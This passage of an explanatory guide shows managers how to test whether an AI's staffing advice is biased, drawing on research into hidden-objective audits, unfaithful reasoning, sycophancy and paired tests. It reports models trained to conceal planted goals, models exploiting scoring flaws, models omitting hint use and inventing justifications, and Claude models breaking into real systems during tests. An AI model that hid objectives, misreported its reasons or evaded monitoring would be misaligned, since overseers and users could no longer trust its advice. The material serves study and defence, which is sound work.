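| The manager asks whether it favours the vendor | Says no, correctly | Says no, falsely |

The first and last rows look almost the same to the manager. The differences appear only when the vendor's interest changes, and a manager with one vendor and one recommendation never sees that happen.

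### Four teams and a planted goal

The best-known attempt to find such a goal is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a scoring system and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

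Auditors can look for a hidden objective in the model's answers, its training data and its internal activity. Direct questions are the weakest method, because a model trained to conceal its objective is trained on exactly such questions. Marks and colleagues introduced a way around this training, which is to have the model write the user's message. A chat model processes a conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn it is, so the auditor can supply the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model continue. The model learned to hide its objective when answering as the assistant, so what it writes as the user may reveal it.

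*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another auditing method, which adds a second, "honest" persona to the model. This persona can draw on the main model's internal state but can't affect its answers. The researchers tried it on an Anthropic test model that exploited scoring flaws and hid the fact. The persona detected the behaviour and named the specific flaw. Anthropic had invented these flaws for the test, so an outside reviewer couldn't have recognised them from general knowledge, and the information must have come from the model itself. But only someone who can train the model can add such a persona.

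Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging. But unlike auditors of a commercial product, auditors in a game of this kind have good reason to expect that there is something to find.

### What automated audits find

Human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions learned the behaviour from example chats and others from documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stricter one.

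The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the results of Petri, an Anthropic tool that runs probing conversations | 30.9% |
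| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the auditor had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

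Detection depended more on how the researchers had trained the model than on the tool. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from example chats and had the stricter training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. That combination may also worry a manager more, since a vendor that wanted to plant a preference could easily write example chats.

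Some of the 14 behaviours would matter in layoff advice. The investigator reliably found flattery and a bias towards self-promotion through ordinary chat, because both show up in everyday answers. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to find. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's results. However, Petri's results lowered the overall success rate by drawing the investigator's attention away from other behaviours.

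One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When it had the two versions with milder training write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this lead and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on the other. A model that slanted its advice only for one vendor's customers could also pass a general audit.

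### What access to a model's internals adds

A model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and these carry information that may not appear in its answer. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the numbers into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs.

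Two of the tools that don't need access to a model's internal activity succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the argument for requiring that access is weaker than it seems. Tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stricter training. One of these tools, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

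The tools often found a clue that the investigator failed to use. When a model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Layoff advice would be even harder to audit. Features about call-handling software that were active while a model read the staff list might indicate a hidden preference for the software, but a sound analysis of whether to buy it would activate them too.

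A different method gives better results under easier conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares the model under audit with a panel of other models. The basic equation is:

r = h − D × z

Here h is the model's internal activity, D is a dictionary of features learned from the reference panel, and z records how active each feature is. The remainder, r, is activity that the panel's features can't explain. The researchers planted three goals in each of two models. One goal was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then broke r down into features and looked for those that were more active when the planted goal was affecting the model's behaviour. The top features for the dessert goal pointed to phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse". Suppressing the features found for each goal removed the behaviour completely, so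 those features helped to cause it.

However, the researchers knew which conversations showed the planted goal, and a company's auditor would have to work that out first. The method also works only if the models on the reference panel don't have the goal. If they all overrated AI, as the models in the salary test by Trabelsi and colleagues did, the subtraction would probably remove the bias the auditor was looking for.

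All these detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted with brief, narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether tools that work on such behaviours also work on ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. But their investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably use the tools better.

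### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose an audit finds nothing. If p is the chance that the model had a hidden objective before the audit, d is the audit's detection rate, and the audit never accuses an innocent model, the remaining chance is:

P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the chance that the model has a hidden goal starts at an invented p = 5%, a clean audit by ordinary chat (detection rate d = 35.5%) lowers it to 3.3%. A clean audit with the best tool in *AuditBench* (d = 58.0%) lowers it to 2.2%, but at the 22.2% average for the hardest models, the chance is still 3.9%. A clean audit is therefore worth having, but most of the manager's confidence would still come from p, which nobody has measured.

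Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate of 35.5% suggests, because success varies widely between behaviours. Chat alone exposed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. Five more attempts to find that scepticism would still miss it about 72% of the time, compared with 11% if each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

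### What a business user can learn from published reports

A manager can do little with the model beyond talking to it. The product doesn't give access to the training data or the model's internal activity, and an ordinary chat window doesn't let the manager remove the chat format or make the model write the user's turn. The manager therefore has to rely on the developer's own reports and whatever outside evaluators say about them.

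Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the more detailed examples, concludes that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing is "very unlikely". It bases this on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way the company trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. In the report's judgement, none of the four alone supports a verdict stronger than "unlikely". Combining them strengthens the case only to the extent that they are independent, and experience with earlier models is partly a record of what the company's tests found. Anthropic also judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. It lists as limitations that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes, and that misalignment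 that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment section of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

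That reasoning does little to reassure a manager about layoff advice. A model may be too limited to cause a catastrophe but still able to slant a staffing memo. The report is also about catastrophic harm, so its conclusion could be true even if the model had a mild preference for replacing support staff.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but questioned whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since the tests might have missed behaviours similar to those they caught.

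Evaluators who get deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence they see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, citing the risk of helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence for them. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on another METR investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game those tests.

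OpenAI is open about similar problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, explains what the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where they fall short. In November, the research organisation Transluce agreed to put staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the plan, but there are no results yet.

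### Is a hidden objective a likely cause of layoff advice?

No published investigation appears to have shown a deployed model giving business advice to serve its own goals. The closest evidence is probably Betley and colleagues' finding that Claude models favoured Anthropic in answers to some questions about investments and careers. That could be a learned tendency rather than a hidden goal, and Claude Fable 5 often volunteered the conflict of interest, which would be odd if it were hiding a goal.

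People who think a hidden objective is unlikely can also cite Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that the models had been told were simulations. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The equivalent in staffing would be a model that gives bad advice because it pursues the manager's 15% savings target too aggressively, but that still serves a goal the manager set.

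A hidden objective would also have to bear on headcount. A secret goal of promoting a dessert would give a model no reason to recommend 36 support staff rather than 60. The same is true of most goals that training might produce by accident. A goal of getting high scores could affect the advice, but mainly by leading the model to tell managers what they like to hear, and a manager would guard against that in the same way as against sycophancy.

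The best argument for a hidden goal is that the tests miss too much for a clean result to prove there is none. Even searches of a developer's own records can fail. Anthropic's first scan for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but that search looked for signs of internet access, which leaves a trace. A recommendation to cut 24 posts when an honest analysis would support cutting 12 leaves no comparable trace.

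People disagree partly because they have different models in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but that future ones still worried him a great deal. On the evidence so far, a manager who gets a suspicious recommendation from a mainstream chatbot should look first at the question, the files and the operator, since researchers have shown that ordinary models respond to all three without any planted goal.

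The developer's reports and METR's reviews don't cover a model that a vendor has trained further. Planting a behaviour through training isn't difficult. For the models that learned from chats, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. A dishonest vendor could more simply put the behaviour in its standing instructions, but training would hide it better if customers began demanding to see those instructions. A manager should also ask whether the vendor has trained the model further, on what data, and whether the company can run the same files through the original model for comparison.

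## Do the reasons an AI gives show why it recommended the cut?

A manager who can't inspect a model's training can still ask why it recommended cutting 24 posts. The model will usually answer that the calls are repetitive, software can answer them, and the team costs too much. Those reasons led to the recommendation if it is sound analysis, but if it came from a vendor's instruction, a tendency learned in training, the manager's own wording or a hidden objective, they may only be a plausible case for a conclusion the model reached another way.

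A model's stated reasoning consists of the reasons it writes before or with its answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Reasons can be true without being faithful. For example, a vendor's assistant might recommend the cut because of its standing instructions but justify it with correct payroll figures.

### The hint experiment

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

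In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models built to reason at length. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a three-page rationale shouldn't reassure a manager.

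In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

These were quiz questions, and the models could probably have answered them without writing any reasoning. Anthropic suggested that a model may be unable to leave out its real reasons on harder tasks, where it needs the written steps. A staffing analysis is harder than a quiz question, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to it.

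### What newer tests found

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a hint drove a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, so some models do far better than the two that Anthropic tested. But the models often failed to acknowledge two kinds of hint that are common in a manager's chat. Their reasoning acknowledged an answer suggested by the user 53.9% of the time, and an earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time.

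In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the hint-driven cases had some acknowledgement in the model's working text, but only about 28.6% had one in the final answer. Many products show only the final answer or a summary of the working, so a manager may not see the acknowledgement.

Asking an AI directly what influenced its answer helps somewhat. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that 11 models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but usually acknowledged them when asked. But forcing models to report hints also led them to report hints that weren't there. A manager can reasonably ask "Did my question suggest an answer?", but neither a yes nor a no is conclusive.

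Newer models are not always easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The evidence that it is harder to monitor comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Experiments with business-like decisions are more relevant to layoffs than quizzes are. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to check for safety problems before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and checking sometimes deducted points too. In nearly all their explanations, the models weighed expected gains against expected losses. Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the check, and compared which changes affected the decision with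 which ones the new explanation mentioned.

| Change | Decisions that switched to checking | Explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes free | 91–100%, depending on the model | 97–100% |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |
| A named report may exist, instead of scattered records | 48–80%, depending on the model | 20–68% |

The explanations described the role of cost well, but they gave too much attention to probability and too little to presentation. Tafveez picked cases where each change could matter, so the switching rates are higher than they would be for ordinary decisions. Still, an AI could easily write a paragraph about the risk of losing customers when that risk hardly affected its advice, and never mention that the vendor's figures came in a polished report.

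A model can also use the same true figure to support either conclusion. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than to otherwise identical applicants. When the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan and a minor one when it approved it. An AI could likewise call a cost of $9 per support call "unsustainable" when recommending staff cuts and "reasonable for this level of service" when advising against them.

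### The case for asking anyway

An explanation can leave out a cause without inventing a false one. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, since any short account of a huge calculation has to omit something. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

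Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something more useful to a manager: whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case. One of their seven tasks was to judge from a short profile whether an employee would soon leave. Other AI models made the predictions, with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated:

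gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the explanation provides 8 of the possible 30 percentage points of improvement, or about 27%. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

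But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women, and cited a principle against intervening. With the sexes swapped, it steered the car into the men.

Training may help models explain their answers more accurately. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answers, and they also improved on kinds of test that the training hadn't included. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. The paper also cites an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions, so the weight of a vendor's claim that its model now explains itself honestly depends heavily on which test the model passed.

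On this evidence, an AI's stated reasons are a poor way to discover its motive. A manager can still treat them as claims about the company and check most of them, whatever the motive was.

### Sorting the reasons

A fact is something that a record can confirm. An estimate is a figure that someone has worked out from evidence, while an assumption fills a gap where there is none. A value judgement is about what the company should care about. An AI's case for cutting 24 of the 60 support posts might sort like this:

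| The AI's reason | Kind | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each post costs $70,000 a year | Fact | Find it in the payroll records, including benefits and taxes |
| The software can handle 40% of the work | Estimate | Try the software on a sample of last quarter's calls |
| Customers won't leave if they wait longer | Assumption | Look at cancellations from the last time the team was short-staffed |
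| Savings this year matter more than keeping experienced staff | Value judgement | Have the managers responsible decide, and record that they did |

All four may appear in one paragraph of a chatbot's answer, stated with equal confidence. Sorting them also shows who has to settle each one. Data cannot settle the last row, so a board that accepts it as part of an "analysis" has let the chatbot's answer set the company's priorities.

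The manager can ask the AI to do the first sorting and to give the file and row behind every fact. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials that similarly marks each input as observed in the patient's record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A staffing report could mark "40% of the work" as unresolved until someone has tried the software.

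Someone other than the model should then check the records. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models relied on a source about as much when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid, and that letting them reason first didn't help. If a vendor's brochure contains an impossible figure, the AI may well base its argument on that figure.

If payroll records show that a support post costs $58,000, and that the $70,000 figure was an average for the whole company, the first-year gain before any lost revenue falls from $900,000 to $612,000. The revenue loss that would wipe out the gain falls from 3.2% to about 2.2%. The manager can see this without knowing whether the model favoured the cut for a bad reason.

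But checking the listed reasons won't show what the list leaves out. The case can be one-sided even if every reason is true, as with the sponsored flights, where the models said nothing false about price or duration. So the manager should also ask for the strongest reasons against the cut and check those in the same way.

### Taking a reason away

A manager can test whether some of the AI's reasons affected its recommendation by using a paired test, which asks the same question twice with one detail changed. Suppose the AI gives as its decisive reason that software can handle 40% of the calls. The manager opens a fresh conversation, uploads the same files with that figure changed to 5%, and asks again. If the advice depended on the figure, it should change.

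The fresh conversation matters because a model's earlier answer can influence its next one, as Young's results show. Changing the file is also better than writing "actually, the software doesn't work", because a sycophantic model might take that remark as a sign that the manager no longer likes the idea, and drop the recommendation for that reason.

A more drastic version makes the cut clearly unprofitable. If, according to the files, thinner support would reduce the firm's revenue by 10%, the firm would lose $2.8 million in profit a year, and the cut would produce a net loss of $1.9 million in the first year and about $1.4 million in the second. If the AI still recommends the cut on financial grounds, it wasn't relying on the finances.

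The clinical-trial researchers hold AI systems to the same standard. If a system names the conditions its decision depends on, changing those conditions should change the decision. They found that when AI models matched patients to trials directly, the matches were reasonably accurate, but the reasons the models gave did not reflect what their decisions depended on. So even when an AI's advice is good, the reasons it gives may not have influenced that advice.

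In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran the test on small open models. Each model chose among several short profiles and named a fact that was missing from one it had rejected. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence instead, and the model kept its original choice.

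The overall results were much less clear. In the clearest comparison, covering about 380 cases, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice in 25 cases where adding an irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. Tests on a second set of models didn't confirm the effect. In another run, the model switched to a profile with an added irrelevant sentence more often when it had previously rejected that profile than when it had never mentioned it, so even an irrelevant edit can change the answer. A manager should therefore also make a harmless edit of similar size, such as changing the furniture budget, and see whether that changes the advice too.

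One run of each version is also not enough. Answers vary from run to run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations have to allow for this. *Would this change your answer?* collected 30 answers to each version and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. In one of its examples, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels. A manager could reasonably start with ten runs of each version. A drop from nine recommendations to three is evidence that the edit mattered, but a drop to seven could easily be chance.

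### When the advice doesn't move

Suppose the manager takes away the software and the AI still recommends 24 cuts, but now says the team is overstaffed because call volume has fallen by 40%. The AI might be giving a new reason to defend a conclusion it had already fixed, or the fall in calls may have been a second good reason all along.

Removing an AI's stated reason may not change its decision, even if the reason was true, because another reason was also sufficient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how common this innocent explanation can be. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The refusal is correct and the AI's explanation is true, but it mentions only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it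 will be refused again because of the home.

The paper covers seven sets of rules, from student aid to computer access. In six of them, when several reasons applied, removing one correct reason almost never reversed the decision. A change reverses the decision only if it undoes at least one necessary part of every reason that would be sufficient alone.

The same logic applies to the support team. If working software and a fall in calls would each be enough to justify the cut, a sound adviser would drop the recommendation only when both reasons are gone. The manager should ask for every reason that would be enough without the others, then ask again with all of them removed. Asking for a complete list helped every open model in Arunkumar V's tests that had room to improve. If the AI still recommends the cut and keeps giving new reasons, something other than those reasons is probably behind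 the recommendation. The test doesn't show whether that is the vendor's instruction, a learned leaning or the wording of the question.

Advice that changes when the figures change can still be biased. A model that favors cuts might drop the recommendation at a 10% loss of revenue but not at 4%. To catch this, the manager can ask only about the first-year result and raise the stated loss in small steps. The recommendation should disappear at about 3.2%. If the AI still recommends the cut at 5%, it is recommending one that loses $500,000 in its first year.

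A company can avoid part of the problem by not letting the model make the decision. The clinical-trial system uses AI models to turn documents into structured conditions, and a conventional logic program decides who is eligible. The program's reasons always match its decision because it derives both from the same conditions, though the AI can still misread a document. For a staffing decision, a company could put the formula for the first-year gain in a spreadsheet and have the AI fill in the inputs, citing a source for each. A biased model could still enter too low a figure for lost revenue, but the finance department could see that figure in a labelled cell and challenge it.

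## Does the recommendation survive changes that should not matter?

An auditor can change a relevant figure in the files to test whether an AI's advice depends on the company's facts, and change an irrelevant detail to test whether it depends on anything else. Suppose an assistant recommends cutting 24 support posts when its owner sells the replacement software, but usually advises against the cut when another firm sells the same software at the same price. The business case is identical, so something else is influencing the advice.

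Each suspected influence calls for its own paired test:

| Detail to change | The two versions | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | The assistant's owner sells the software, or an unrelated firm does | Commercial interest |
| The user's leaning | "I'm inclined to cut", or "I'm inclined to keep everyone" | Sycophancy |
| The order of the options | The cut comes first, or last | Noise from the format |
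| The word "AI" | "An AI system" takes over the calls, or "an outside service" does | Learned leaning |

The table has no row for a hidden objective because the manager would have to guess the objective before testing for it. If the objective were to raise a vendor's income, though, changing the vendor could expose it.

### Which details are really irrelevant

A manager can change the seller named in the vendor's quote but usually can't change the assistant's standing instructions. If the assistant is instructed to promote automation regardless of who sells it, changing the seller won't affect the recommendation, and the bias will remain. Only the operator, or an auditor with the operator's cooperation, can remove that instruction.

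The new name can also introduce a bias. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test with ten skincare products that had the same price, rating and description. One had a real brand name and nine had invented ones, and the real brand won all 670 trials. A manager who replaces a famous vendor with a made-up one may therefore be measuring the effect of fame, so an equally well-known rival is a better substitute.

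The test matters most when the software and the assistant run on models from the same developer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their AI assistant recommendations, compared with 15% for other developers' models. The models did not favour their developers' other products.

Sometimes a detail that seems irrelevant carries real information. When Betley and colleagues mentioned an investment in a particular company before asking about the AI bubble, some models took the question to be about that company. The researchers therefore added a question about whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, with one company tagged at the end of a quoted tweet. Two Claude models still gave answers that favoured Anthropic, which is harder to justify as a reasonable reading of the question.

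Replacing "AI system" with "outside call centre" needs similar care because the two may fail in different ways. Both versions should state the same capacity, price and error rate. A manager's preference might also reflect knowledge of the team that isn't in the files, so the test message should state the preference without giving reasons.

### Why one pair of answers isn't enough

Betley and colleagues also asked models to estimate how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. In the prompt, the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other runs reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time,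 and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and kept revising until it reached 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was giving an honest estimate. Nobody could identify the bias from the final number, because 36 million is a perfectly reasonable guess. An estimate that software can handle 40% of a firm's calls could be biased in the same way. (Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's own chat product often reduced the giraffe bias greatly, so a company should test the product it will actually use.)

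Even without bias, a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Suppose a company runs each version of the seller test 40 times. The assistant advises the cut in 28 runs when its owner sells the replacement and in 16 when it doesn't, or 70% against 40%. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is 30 points plus or minus about 21, or roughly 9 to 51 points. Ownership probably matters, but its effect could be modest or large. If there were only ten runs of each version, with seven recommendations in one and four in the other, the difference would still be 30 points, but the interval would run from about −12 to 72, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

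The same data allow a rough estimate of how many runs were biased. Betley and colleagues assume that a biased run always gives the favoured answer, while an unbiased run behaves as it would without the influence:

share of biased runs = (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − p₂)

In the invented test, that comes to 0.30/0.60, or half of the 40 runs. Eight of those 20 runs would have recommended the cut anyway, so the owner's interest added 12 recommendations, though nobody can tell which ones.

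A company can learn more from the same number of runs by matching them. It could write 40 versions of the case, varying the wording and the order of the options, and run each version under both owners. Suppose the assistant recommends the cut under both owners in 13 versions, under neither in 9, only when the seller owns it in 15, and only when the other firm owns it in 3. The totals are again 28 and 16. McNemar's test, a standard method for matched results, uses only the 18 versions in which the answer changed with the owner. If ownership made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

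It helps to decide in advance how large a difference matters. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, chose a limit of 10 percentage points and sorted results into three groups:

- Swayed: the difference is at least 10 points and its interval excludes zero.
- Within the limit: the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.
- Inconclusive: everything else.

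The invented seller test would count as "swayed", and the more careful interval formula gives about 8 to 48 points. Showing that a model isn't swayed takes far more runs. If the assistant recommends the cut about half the time in both versions, the company needs roughly 200 runs of each before the interval fits within the limit, so ten runs that show no difference are weak reassurance.

Running all four tests in the table also raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the details mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. The company should repeat any surprising result before confronting the vendor with it.

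### Fresh conversations and ordinary noise

Each run should start in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. Otherwise the assistant may remember that this manager wanted a cut last week. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested personal advice with earlier conversations and with stored user profiles, and found that such context often increased sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Adding 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of impersonal analysis lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points on average, so length alone didn't cause the increase.

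The order of the options can also change an answer. Researchers have found this in strategy and moral dilemmas, and it happens in other tasks too. When AI judges compared pairs of summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested specialised decision models and found reversal rates from 0% to 33%. A company therefore can't rely on a figure measured on another model. Shuffling the options on every run keeps a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a preference for cutting staff.

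An adviser should also give the same recommendation whether a plan is described as "keep 36 posts" or "lose 24". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, presenting each decision once with the chance of success and once with the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but almost never from yes to no (0.6%). Nearly all of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", which still matters if a manager takes "uncertain" as permission to go ahead.

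In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for different wordings. Every paired test needs a baseline like this. If the AI recommends the cut in 28 of 40 runs one morning and 20 of 40 that afternoon with identical files, an eight-run difference between two sellers is weak evidence that the seller matters.

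Chandramouli and Gernand found even larger effects when models chose between a sure result and a gamble. The six models they tested chose the sure result 27 to 79 points less often when the options described losses instead of gains. Letting the models read more about the options usually narrowed the gap, but it fell within the 10-point limit in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of reading. These were older models answering without step-by-step reasoning. The paper cites a study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely unaffected, so a current reasoning model may do much better on this test.

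### The model's opinion and the user's

Changing the user's leaning can reveal both whether a model follows the user and whether it has a view of its own that it keeps returning to. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured the two separately. They put 220 contested questions to six models, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, technology choices and how far to trust AI. They asked each question in four ways:

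- Forced choice: the model has to pick a side, which the researchers treat as its own.
- Advocacy: the user asks for the best argument for one side.
- Hypothetical: the user passes on a question, mentions leaning towards one side, and asks for help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user has to make the decision, and again mentions a leaning.

Every request started a fresh conversation. The researchers asked for the forced choice six times per question and made the other requests three times for each side. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4. The researchers then aligned the scores so that +4 meant full support for the model's own side and −4 meant full support for the other.

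Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and b the score when the user leans away from it. Then:

own influence = (a + b)/2

ask influence = (a − b)/2

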